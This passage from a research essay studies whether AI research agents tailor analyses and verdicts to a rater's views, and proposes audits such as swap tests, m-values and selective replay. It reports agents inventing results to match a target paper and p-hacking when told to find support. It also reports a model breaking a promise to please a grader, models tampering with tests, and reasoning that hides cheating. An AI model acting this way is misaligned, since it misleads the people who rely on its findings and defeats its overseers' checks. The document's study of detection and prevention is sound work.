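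With the ordinary prompt, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3. The second prompt opened with a sentence that gave the agent an anti-immigration belief. The average estimate barely changed for either agent. Support rose to 5 runs for Claude Code and 4 for Codex. Chance could explain both increases, but a comparison with only 20 runs per prompt would usually miss a true rise from 10% to 25%. The belief seemed to change some methods. For example, Claude Code included more countries, and Codex added more controls for differences between countries and years. But these changes didn't shift the estimates up or down, and they were little like the choices that separate anti-immigration researchers from neutral ones.

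The third prompt told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, but its estimates changed far less. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could also be due to chance. Codex went from 3 supporting runs to 5, and its estimates barely changed.

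Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias lies in interpretation, not estimation. They trace it to a lack of decision rules, which state in advance what would count as support, such as four of six estimates being negative and statistically significant. Claude Code included a rule in 11 of 20 plans with the ordinary prompt, but in only 8 when told to find support.

But missing rules can't be the main cause. Among runs with a rule in the plan, none of the 11 with the ordinary prompt supported the hypothesis, while at least 6 of the 8 told to find support did. The agent seems to have written rules and then reached its verdict without them, since only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 under the ordinary prompt. So a rule in the plan gives little protection if the agent that wrote it also decides whether to apply it.

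In the oversight example, the verdict concerns models that don't exist yet. No significance threshold can settle that question, so an agent would have even more freedom in choosing a verdict from its estimates than Claude Code had here.

A more charitable reading is that Claude Code followed the user's request for the results that best fit the hypothesis. The harm comes when someone else reads the conclusion without knowing about that request.

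### Why a belief mattered in one study and not in the other

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6), checked with Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) |
| How the agent got its belief | A paragraph, with a reminder in every round | One sentence at the start |
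| Comparison | Two opposing beliefs | One belief and no stated belief |
| Models fitted per run | 100, in ten rounds | About 53 for Claude Code and 18 for Codex, with the ordinary prompt |
| Estimate compared | The one that the agent chose to report | The average of all that it fitted |
| Effect of the belief | Wide gap in estimates | No detectable change |

Whether a study finds bias may depend most on which estimates it compares. Suppose two agents with opposing beliefs fit the same 100 models, and the estimates follow a normal distribution. If each agent reports the estimate most favourable to its belief, the two reports will lie about five standard deviations apart. The average of all 100 estimates is the same for both agents, so a researcher who compared averages would find no bias. Miao and colleagues would detect this selection in the estimates, while Alizadeh and colleagues could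 detect it only in the verdict.

The agents in Miao's study didn't go nearly that far. The middle 95% of all the estimates that passed review spanned about 4.0 percentage points, so a gap of 2.0 points is roughly two standard deviations. Selection can't be the whole explanation either, because the averages of the two groups had already diverged by the tenth round.

The repeated rounds seem to have caused that drift. After one round, when Miao's agents had fitted ten models each, their beliefs had made almost no difference. An agent that fits its models in one or two large batches has fewer chances to react to an unwelcome result. Miao also instructed agents to vary their methods widely and not to settle on one early, so each agent had many results to choose from.

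Miao and colleagues' prompts were stronger than Alizadeh's. They gave the agent a belief, but also told it to approach its analysis from its own perspective and to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible. Every round then began with an instruction to recall that perspective. Miao and colleagues nonetheless describe these prompts as stating only a belief. Alizadeh's prompt stated a belief and a policy preference in one sentence, and the agent had to decide whether either was relevant to the analysis.

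Part of the difference comes from what was compared. If two opposing beliefs shift an agent equally far from neutral, the gap between them is twice the gap between either one and a neutral agent. Alizadeh and colleagues tested only the anti-immigration side, so they were looking for a smaller effect.

The choice of model could also matter. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 consistently preferred different methods, so changing the model can change the analysis even when the prompt stays the same. But preferring certain methods isn't the same as being susceptible to beliefs. Miao's team also found a similar gap with GPT-5.4, so the effect isn't unique to Sonnet.

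In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) found evidence that newer and more capable models are not necessarily better at resisting cues about the outcome someone wants. They generated data on prices at 50 hospitals before and after a merger, with a known effect built in, and asked 14 models to analyse it. Some prompts were neutral, while others contained such cues. The models most likely to reach the right answer with a neutral prompt were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most in response to the cues.

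Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that sees more defensible analyses has more ways to reach the wanted answer, and may also be better at working out what that answer is. They found only a tendency among models, on one simulated problem. Still, their result makes model capability a poor explanation for why Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 stayed steady.

The repeated rounds and the single reported estimate are the most likely causes, because the gap grows at both points in Miao's logs. Real research projects have both features. An agent usually revises its work several times, often after comments from the person who will rate it, and its report leads with one main result.

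### Beliefs and instructions to find support

In Alizadeh's study, an instruction to find support changed Claude Code's verdicts much more than a belief did. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) compared the two in nearly 5,000 runs, using two models from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The agents analysed three datasets to test, respectively, whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI help makes programmers slower, and whether television news brings people's policy views closer to their ideology. The researchers chose in advance the quantity that agents had to estimate.

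The researchers wrote five prompts. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one described it as plausible. The other two told the agent to look for support, and the stronger of these openly encouraged it to search for a favourable result. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with this strongest prompt than with the prompt that called it implausible. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference, so most of the increase came from telling the agent to look for support.

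The prompts that sought support also produced worse research. An AI auditor rejected more than half of the runs under those two prompts, mostly for faults such as invented outputs or an estimate of the wrong quantity. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the other prompts. Outcomes still varied with the prompt among the accepted runs.

An instruction to confirm can also lead agents to invent results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Code and Codex could recompute published results from the original data and code. In ten of the 221 tasks, essential material was missing and the right answer was that the result couldn't be reproduced. Both agents scored 100% on these ten tasks until the researchers added the published paper and an instruction to choose the analyses that best matched it. Claude Code's accuracy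 then fell to 70% and Codex's to 60%. In the failed cases, the agents filled the gaps with numbers from the paper. On the test as a whole, Codex did better with the added paper and instruction, partly because it gave up less often, and Claude Code's score hardly changed.

When the team supplied the paper without any instruction, Claude Code's accuracy on the impossible tasks had already fallen to 63.3%, so the instruction probably did not cause its errors. Codex's accuracy was 90% without the instruction, so the instruction does seem to have contributed to Codex's errors. Neither figure is precise, because there were only ten tasks. But the Claude Code result suggests that knowing a target answer can be enough to draw an agent toward it. A rater who attaches a favourite paper to a task may supply a target in the same way.

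Agents sometimes resist pressure to produce a particular result. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, tested the two agents on data from four political science studies that had found little or no effect. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. As Balani and Panda describe the study, the agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts and refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented searching for significant results as legitimate research practice, the agents searched systematically through alternative models. They inflated their estimates most where the original study's design left the most room for choice.

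Balani and Panda similarly found that no instruction led their model to a wrong conclusion when the data clearly showed that another variable explained the effect. A contested question in alignment leaves more room for tailoring than either of these cases, because the schools disagree even about which evidence is relevant.

The agents' own caution is useful but unreliable. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) treats it as no substitute for a statistical correction, because an agent that sometimes avoids p-hacking may still have p-hacked the result it just reported.

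### Assigned beliefs and a rater's beliefs

In all these experiments, the researchers put the preference into the prompt. Miao's team and Alizadeh's team told the agent that it held a belief, not that its reader did. An agent that plays a partisan scientist may treat a partisan reading of the data as part of the role, so one that only writes for a partisan rater might stick more closely to the evidence.

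The difference could also have the opposite effect. An agent can recognise and refuse an explicit request for significant results, as Asher's agents did. When an agent knows the rater's school but has no explicit request to refuse, it may adjust its work to suit the rater without considering whether it should.

Two of the studies come closer to testing a rater's influence. Bertran and colleagues described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, much as a rater might in passing, and found a modest effect. Allen and Peterson gave cues about the desired outcome without stating anyone's belief, and found that many capable models responded. In both studies the prompt still contained the preference, so no agent had to infer it from a name, a reading list or comments on a draft.

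None of the experiments rewarded an agent for the verdict it reached. Developers had already trained the models partly on human ratings, so some of the behaviour may come from earlier rewards, but the experiments can't show whether it does. Training on scores from one school's raters could strengthen the behaviour, as happened with the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on exploitable users, or weaken it if the raters marked down thin or one-sided analyses. But raters normally see only the final report, so a high score for a welcome verdict would also reinforce the search that produced it, including leaving out any analyses that gave unwelcome results.

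## How to tell whether an agent is tailoring its work

Someone who reads only the finished report will often miss tailoring, because the report can look sound whichever verdict it reaches. In a study by Miao and colleagues, agents given opposing beliefs drew opposing conclusions from the same data. An AI reviewer built on a different company's model then read a summary of each analysis, about as detailed as the account in a published paper, and judged whether any error was serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of 160 reports (86%), at similar rates for both sides.

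Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics also judged 40 of the reports, three reviewers to a report, without knowing that an AI had written them. For 31 reports (78%), at least two of the three found no major error. The reviewers agreed only weakly, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a single reviewer's pass means little. The pass rates are probably also slightly high, because another agent had repaired faulty statistics before the review. Even a perfect reviewer of the summary would not see the 99 other analyses that each agent ran, or what the agent would have concluded with the opposite belief. Detecting tailoring therefore requires comparing an agent's work with what the same agent does in other circumstances.

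### Swapping the rater

The simplest comparison, a swap test, changes only the cue about the rater. An auditor keeps the research question, dataset and library of papers the same and writes three versions of the prompt. One says a School A researcher will score the report, and another says a School B researcher will. The third contains unrelated text of the same length, because Jain and colleagues found that even irrelevant context can make a model more agreeable.

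The auditor then runs the agent many times with each version, because even runs with the same prompt will differ. The agent is tailoring if its reports for School A raters differ more from its reports for School B raters than reports for the same kind of rater differ from one another. To check, the auditor can shuffle the School A and School B labels among the reports thousands of times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a gap as large as the real one.

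| What may change | What to compare between cues |
|---|---|
| Wording | How often a judge who sees the text without its verdict or references can guess the rater's school |
| Citations | The share of references from each school's literature, and whether the report relies on each source or dismisses it |
| Analysis | Which analyses the agent logged, and how far the reported estimate lies from the average of them all |
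| Verdict | The shares of "yes", "mixed" and "no" |

Smaller effects take more runs to detect. In the invented oversight example, an agent trained by raters who have a small match bonus and miss the overreach writes "yes" in 39% of reports for School A raters and 14% of reports for School B raters. An auditor would need about 48 reports per cue for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the raters notice the overreach, the rates fall to 15% and 5%, and the auditor would need about 140 reports per cue. Runs by Miao's team cost about $1.68 each, so even the larger test would cost under $500 at that price, though a long research project would cost far more per run.

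*Inference after coding agents* describes something close to a swap test on the immigration data. One prompt to GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, was written in the voice of a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted the most compelling finding for a policy brief. In 13 of 20 runs, the agent led with a result unwelcome to such a think tank, that countries with more immigrants showed less support for helping the unemployed. With an equivalent anti-immigration prompt, it led with the same result in 11 of 20 runs. The user's leaning made no visible difference, although a test with 20 runs per prompt would miss a modest one.

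The team also repeated Miao and colleagues' experiment. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used originally, agents with opposing beliefs again reported opposing results, and their average z-scores differed by 4.5. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the differences were only 0.4 and 0.2, and they ran opposite to the agents' beliefs. The result of a swap test therefore applies only to the model tested, and an auditor has to repeat the test for each new release. The experiment also didn't train agents on one school's ratings, so it doesn't rule out tailoring in agents that learn from such ratings.

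A swap test can't detect an agent that learned to give every rater one school's verdicts, though questions with known answers can expose that leaning. If the prompt announces the rater's school, a capable model may also realise it is being tested and behave neutrally. Natural cues, such as a signature on a comment, are less conspicuous. A reading list is a poor cue because swapping it changes the agent's evidence as well as its guess about the rater.

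### Changing what the agent believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, change a model's beliefs through further training rather than through the prompt, a method called contrastive belief updates. They first describe a fictional world in which an automated grader rewards one coding style, such as building lists in a single compact expression, while another authority (the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law) favours the opposite, such as explicit loops. A language model expands each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, and the researchers train a copy of the model on them. They train a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences. The documents describe what each authority wants but never how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

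Both copies then solve the same programming tasks. If R is the share of solutions in style f, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers f, other authority opposes f) − R(grader opposes f, other authority prefers f)

A positive gap means the model's work shifts toward the grader's preference. The researchers usually convert the two shares to log-odds before comparing them, because a style that already appears in nearly every solution has little room to become more common.

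The test needs a second authority with the opposite preference because models assume that one authority shares another's views. In early trials, the researchers taught a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership that EU law favoured the compact style. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and switched to that style. If the test states only one preference, a model that serves the grader looks the same as one that assumes its users want what the grader wants.

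To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap favoured the right authority for all three versions, and the version trained to please graders favoured them over users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's preference for graders. They may be right, but this version is also the closest of the three to an agent that pleases a particular rater.

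The clearest result on real models comes from a test of honesty in versions of o3 saved before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when documents had led it to believe that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when those beliefs were reversed. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the late version's two rates shows that its honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. The documents did not teach it to lie, since it had broken the promise at roughly the higher rate before it saw them.

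The measure also detected models that cheat. When Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it learned to tamper with the tests, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points. The same kind of training raised the gap only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model that Redwood had independently judged to be less affected by the training.

An auditor could adapt the method by training one copy of a research agent on documents in which raters reward confidence that oversight methods will carry over to stronger models, and another on documents in which raters reward doubt. Both sets of documents would say that the developer wants the opposite of what the raters reward. If the agent tailors its verdict, each copy would side with its raters. This result would be harder to interpret than a change in coding style, because an expert's view of oversight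 can be evidence about oversight itself.

Højmark's team also list limits that matter for research agents. They mostly used short programming tasks, and the evidence that the tendency grows comes from one training run. Models often failed to recall the new beliefs in complex settings, and a research project that lasts for hours is such a setting. A gap of zero could therefore mean either that the model doesn't care about the grader or that it did not absorb the documents. The method also requires permission to train the model, which outside auditors of commercial agents rarely have.

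### Checking for selective reporting

To detect an agent that runs many acceptable analyses and reports the one that suits the rater, an auditor needs to know how typical the reported result is of the results that the agent could have reported. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value. Let T(D, A) be the result, such as a z-score, that analysis A gives on dataset D, and let Π be a distribution over analyses without major errors. For a reported result t,

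m = 2 × min{P(T(D, A) ≤ t), P(T(D, A) ≥ t)}

where A varies according to Π and D stays fixed. A p-value does the reverse, holding the analysis fixed and considering other data that might have turned up. If only 2% of acceptable analyses give a result as high as the reported one, m is 0.04.

Π is unknown, so the researchers estimate it by having agents with opposing and neutral beliefs analyse the data repeatedly. They log every model the agents fit and discard the ones that fail review. On the immigration question, this left 4,392 analyses and cost about $100. The middle 95% of their z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The researchers then computed m-values for 897 analyses by human teams. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the teams had reported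 typical analyses.

*Inference after coding agents* objects that the m-value depends on who is in the reference group. Adding some extremely anti-immigration agents would make an extreme anti-immigration result look ordinary, even if the data and the result stayed the same. Miao and colleagues accept that the choice of agents and prompts matters, but rebuilding the distribution with a different company's agent produced very similar rankings of the human results. The objection is more serious for schools of thought, because an auditor building the reference group must decide which schools' analyses count as reasonable, and the schools may disagree about that.

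The team behind *Inference after coding agents* prefers a method called selective replay, which relies on the fact that researchers can reset an agent and run it again. After the agent has reported an analysis and its p-value, the researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's code on each. They sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at least as small as the original, and the rest. A fresh agent with the original prompt then analyses each subsample from scratch, and the researchers count how often it picks the same analysis. If the agent chose its analysis without regard to the results, it would pick it equally often in both groups. The selection multiplier is

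λ = P(agent picks the analysis, given favourable data) / P(agent picks the analysis)

and the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one.

In the think-tank case, GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.0123. Fresh agents picked the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (6.4%). If immigration had no effect, favourable data would turn up 1.23% of the time, so agents would pick this analysis at an overall rate of 0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4%, or about 6.5%. Dividing 15.8% by 6.5% gives a multiplier of about 2.4 and a corrected p-value of about 0.03, which is still significant. The m-value of the same result was 0.23, which showed no sign of selection.

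The correction matters more when there is no real effect. The team simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result on 97 of 99 datasets. After correction, only 5.1% remained significant, about the rate expected by chance. However, the corrected test also misses more real effects. It detected a real rise of 6.2 percentage points in employment about half the time, compared with 79% for a test specified in advance.

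Selective replay assumes that the agent describes its analysis truthfully and judges correctly whether two analyses match, which is hard to rely on if the auditor suspects the agent. The prompt must also stay the same, which rules out comments on drafts, one of the most likely ways for an agent to learn a rater's school. The multiplier measures a preference for significant results, not for one school's conclusions. An auditor could test for the latter by grouping the subsamples by the school their results favour, then comparing the multipliers for School A and School B raters.

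### When a rater's opinion is evidence

All these tests face the objection that raters are experts, so an agent that moves toward a rater's view may be learning from the rater rather than tailoring its work. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much deference to users is a general tendency to revise answers given new information, with too much weight on unsupported claims. They gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the sentence came from a professor or a textbook than when the user stated it as a personal belief. The models also followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher.

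The same researchers then separated the user's role as a source of information from their role as an audience. In one condition, they told the model that the user would see its answer and could respond. In the other, they said only a private grader would see it. The user's mistaken belief swayed the models by about the same amount in both conditions. Models that ignored what they were told about the audience would have produced the same result, so the researchers also asked the models who would see the answer and gave them a points game in which the best move depended on who that was.

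This is strong evidence against flattery as the main cause of errors on factual questions, but it doesn't apply well to biased raters. In both conditions the model learned that its score depended only on factual correctness. When a rater gives a match bonus, the agent's score also depends on agreeing with the rater, and a contested question has no settled answer for the agent to return to.

To separate learning from tailoring, an auditor can put the same written opinion from a School A expert into every prompt and vary only who will score the report. If the agent's verdict changes with the scorer, the agent is tailoring. The auditor can also keep the scorer fixed and add or remove the opinion. If the verdict changes then, the agent is responding to information, perhaps too strongly.

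Bayes' rule gives a rough standard for how far an opinion should move the agent:

odds after the opinion = odds before × P(opinion if "yes" is correct) / P(opinion if "yes" is wrong)

Suppose School A members say "yes" 90% of the time when a method carries over to stronger models, and 80% of the time when it doesn't. An agent that is 50% confident that a method carries over should move only to 53% after a "yes", but to 33% after a "no", because School A members rarely say "no". An agent that learns from its raters should therefore respond most to opinions that go against the rater's school, while an agent that tailors to the school would respond most to opinions that match it.

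If the rater has expressed no opinion and the auditor assigns raters by coin toss, the rater's school is unrelated to the right answer. The two probabilities in the formula are then equal, so any movement is unjustified. The auditor should tell the agent about the coin toss, because the agent might otherwise infer that the rater was chosen to suit the question.

A swap test should also check that the agent still responds to valid criticism. In Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's comparison, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But Opus 5 also accepted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of all the suggestions were correct, so a low acceptance rate is not necessarily a good sign. Prompts that warned models against deferring to users also made them less responsive to reliable sources. An agent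 could therefore score perfectly on a swap test by ignoring everyone, including a rater who has found a real flaw. To check for this, the auditor can plant an error in a draft, have a rater from each school point it out, and count how often the agent fixes it.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

An agent may write in its reasoning that it is choosing a verdict to suit the rater, but it may also misdescribe the choice or not mention the rater. In the think-tank case, GPT-6-Luna wrote in its log that its run through six outcomes was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then led with the outcome that had the clearest negative estimate, and selective replay showed that favourable results made that choice more likely. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes,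 even where the model never mentioned grading.

Penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for cheating also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

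A developer who penalises an agent for mentioning a rater's school in its reasoning could end up with an agent that still tailors its reports but no longer mentions the school. A safer approach is to leave the reasoning out of the score and use it to choose which reports to examine with a swap test.

### An experiment on the whole process

No published experiment appears to train research agents on ratings from rival schools and then test them for tailoring. One could start by recruiting about ten raters from each of two alignment schools, say the iterative school and the school that expects today's methods to fail on superintelligence. A questionnaire on contested questions would identify each school's members better than reputation would. Before any training, the raters would score pairs of reports that were identical except for the verdict, which would directly measure how much they favor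 verdicts that match their school's views. If neither school favored matching verdicts, training would have no such bias to amplify.

Otherwise, the researchers would fit a reward model to each school's ratings and train several copies of one agent on the same tasks.

| Copy | What the agent learns about the rater | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Known school | The rater's school, in every prompt | That school's reward model |
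| Hidden school | Nothing | The same, with schools assigned at random |
| Cross-school | One rater's school | The average of both schools' reward models |
| Single school (one copy for each) | Nothing | Always the same school's reward model |
| Answer key | Nothing | Correctness alone |

The tasks need known answers, so that the researchers can tell a justified change of verdict from a tailored one. Some could use simulated data, with or without a planted effect. Others could draw on the dispute about stronger models by showing the agent how an oversight method performed on older models and asking it to predict the method's performance on a newer one, for which the researchers already had unpublished results. Those results would show how well the method carried over to one newer generation of models, but not whether it would carry over to superintelligence.

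After training, the researchers would run swap tests on every copy. If the worry is right, the gap between the two cues should widen in the known-school copy, and its answers should become less accurate in whichever direction the rater's school leans. It would count against the worry if the gap were no wider than before training and accuracy had not fallen for either school.

That null result would be convincing only if the raters had scored work higher when it matched their school, the agent could name the rater's school when asked, and the tests had detected tailoring in a copy of the agent deliberately trained to please one school. The tests would also need enough reports. For a verdict that the agent gives about a quarter of the time, ruling out a change of more than ten percentage points takes about 144 reports per cue, and ruling out a change of more than five takes about 576.

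The ratings would be the main expense. Each rater in Gu and colleagues' study of scientific taste scored 2,000 ideas. If a school's ten raters split 2,000 full reports between them, at half an hour per report, each would need 100 hours. The opening comparison of reports that are identical except for their opposite verdicts would take a small part of that time and show whether the rest was worth doing.

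## Hiding the rater's school from the agent, and the conclusion from the rater

An agent can tailor a report only if it has some idea of the rater's school of thought, and a rater can reward a welcome conclusion only after reading it. A developer can therefore blind either one by withholding that information.

### What a blinded agent learns

An agent that can't tell who will score its report gets the highest expected score by writing for the average of its possible raters. In the invented oversight example, where "mixed" is the accurate verdict, the agent gains by answering "yes" only when p, the probability that the rater belongs to School A, is above 0.8.

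When p is one half, "yes" and "no" each earn 0.7 on average because one school's bonus cancels the other's penalty, while "mixed" still earns 1.0. At β = 5, each slanted verdict has a weight of exp(3.5) ≈ 33, and "mixed" has a weight of exp(5) ≈ 148. Training then cuts slanted verdicts from 50% of reports to about 18%, as it would if the raters had no match bonus.

More generally, with a match bonus of b and a noticed drop in quality of d, slanting toward School A pays when

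b(2p − 1) > d

An unsure agent therefore learns to behave the same way as one that knows the rater's school but is offered a smaller bonus, b(2p − 1). The table shows how often the agent writes "yes" after training at β = 5 with a bonus of 0.5. Before training, it writes "yes" 25% of the time.

| Probability that the rater is from School A | Raters notice the overreach (d = 0.3) | Raters miss the overreach (d = 0) |
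|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 25% |
| 67% | 20% | 49% |
| 80% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 45% | 78% |
| 100% | 57% | 85% |

It makes no difference how the agent arrives at its probability. It might be 90% sure that a rater belongs to School A because the rater's name leaked, or only because nine in ten of the panel do. A developer who hides every name but recruits such a panel still gets an agent that writes "yes" in 45% of its reports, including those for School B raters.

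Blinding also does nothing to stop the agent from catering to a preference that both schools share, such as one for confident prose, because the agent can assume every rater has it. And if raters miss the overreach, even weak cues are harmful. Raising p from 50% to 67%, as a single paper on a reading list might, nearly doubles the share of "yes" reports in the right-hand column.

These figures assume that raters reward agreement as much as they punish disagreement. When Mahoney's reviewers recommended whether to publish, they only punished disagreement. Suppose that "yes" is the accurate verdict and has a perceived quality of 1.0, while "mixed" has 0.7 and "no" has 0.4. Raters subtract 1.0 from a verdict that opposes their school and add nothing to one that agrees. When p is one half, "yes" scores 0.5 on average and "mixed" scores 0.7. Training at β = 5 would cut "yes" from 25% of reports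 to 15% and raise "mixed" to 84%. The blinded agent would learn to answer "mixed" even when the evidence favoured one side.

### People who don't know their audience

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested how people respond to the same uncertainty about an evaluator's views. They asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. One group answered anonymously, and everyone else expected to justify their answers to another participant in a recorded conversation. The researchers told some that this person was consistently liberal, others that the person was consistently conservative, and the rest nothing about the person's views.

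Half the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before rating the policies, and half rated the policies first. The table gives their average position and the complexity of their written thoughts, both from 1 to 7. A higher position is more liberal. For complexity, someone who sees only one side scores 1, and someone who recognises two sides without relating them scores 3.

| Expected audience | Position (thoughts first) | Complexity (thoughts first) | Position (rating first) | Complexity (rating first) |
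|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 1.56 | 4.64 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 2.05 | 4.50 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 | 4.71 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 | 4.67 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those who knew the audience's views moved toward them. Those who didn't know stayed close to the anonymous group's position and thought about the issues in more complex ways. Tetlock and colleagues call this preemptive self-criticism, or trying to anticipate objections from any direction. The average barely moved, though they had considered that people might simply retreat to the middle of the scale. An agent that might face either school has a similar reason to answer both schools' objections, as long as raters give credit for it.

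People who rated the policies first did not shift significantly toward their audience's views, even though they knew who the audience would be. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the shift to be almost automatic, but they concluded that people shifted by thinking the issue through from the audience's point of view, which takes time. A research agent on a long project has plenty of time to do this, so a developer could withhold the rater's identity until the agent has settled on a verdict. However, people who had committed themselves and expected to defend their answers then wrote simpler, more one-sided thoughts. An agent that learned about the rater late might likewise spend its effort defending its verdict.

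Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes much the same pattern in a 1983 experiment by Tetlock. People who knew their audience's views shifted toward them without thinking in more complex ways, while people who didn't know the views thought in more complex ways and didn't shift. The summary also describes a study based on a murder trial, in which accountability improved people's thinking only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would be held accountable.

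*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability weakens bias, amplifies it or has no effect on it. A chapter published by the National Academies lists better-calibrated probability estimates and closer attention to contrary evidence among the benefits of accountability, and defensiveness and distraction by uninformative cues among the harms. People who answer to audiences with conflicting demands may also avoid the decision. *Coping with accountability cross-pressures* (Green and colleagues, 2000) examines evasions such as passing the buck and procrastinating, as well as more effortful attempts at compromise. A research agent could evade a verdict by calling for more research.

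The 1989 experiment can't show whether complex thinkers reached better answers, because the policy questions had no agreed answers. Its participants also had opinions of their own and expected a conversation rather than a score. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people shift their views toward an audience's and return to their own when the audience disappears. An agent trained on thousands of biased ratings may have no independent position to return to.

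### Hiding the rater in practice

Removing names and profiles from the prompt is easy, and the agent loses little except some idea of how much its reader knows. A developer can make up for that by describing every reader the same way, such as "an expert in machine learning". But the agent may still be able to identify people from the remaining text. Rewording the text helps, as Desai and colleagues found with peer reviews, but an agent may need less information to guess a rater's school than to identify the rater.

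A stronger measure is to pick the rater at random after the agent has submitted its report, so that the prompt can't contain anything about the rater. This also separates the person who asks the question from the person who scores the answer, which removes the incentive to tailor the report to whoever wrote the question. The question may still lead the agent toward one school's literature.

With random assignment, the agent can still tailor its work to the panel's overall leaning, and the rater may know less about the subject. Li found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health who were close to an applicant's work judged it better but were also more biased. A developer can restrict the draw to specialists, but if nine of the ten specialists on a topic belong to School A, the agent again has a 90% chance of drawing a School A rater, as in the 90% row of the table.

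Comments on drafts are the most harmful cue to remove, because the same comment can reveal the expert's school and point out a real flaw. Without them, the agent would repeat mistakes that a reader could have pointed out. An editor could pass on only requests that anyone can check, such as a missing control condition or an arithmetic error. But the editor would probably then leave out a School B expert's objection that the study never tested a model able to defeat the oversight method.

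It may work better to have one expert comment and another, chosen at random, score the work. The agent can then use the criticism, and the comment reveals little about the scorer. The comments reveal more if the agent sees them from many experts and works out the leaning of the whole panel. A developer can estimate how much the agent could learn by training a separate model to guess the scorer's school from everything in the agent's prompt. If that model is right two times in three, the agent may well be able to do the same.

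### Training the agent to disregard the cue

Some cues to the rater's school have to stay in the prompt because the agent needs the material that contains them. Consistency training leaves these cues in place and trains the model to respond as it would without them. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes the aim as giving the same answer to prompts that mean the same thing but reveal different user preferences.

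Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced a simple version in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They recorded a model's reasoning and answer to a question, added a cue such as a user's suggested answer, and trained the model to give the recorded response to the altered prompt. The method needs no answer key. Before this training, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, chose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when a cue pointed to it. Training cut this gap to 3 points on new tasks with the same kind of cue. Across eight other kinds of bias, it cut the average gap from 43 points to 27, while control training on ordinary prompts cut it to 38.

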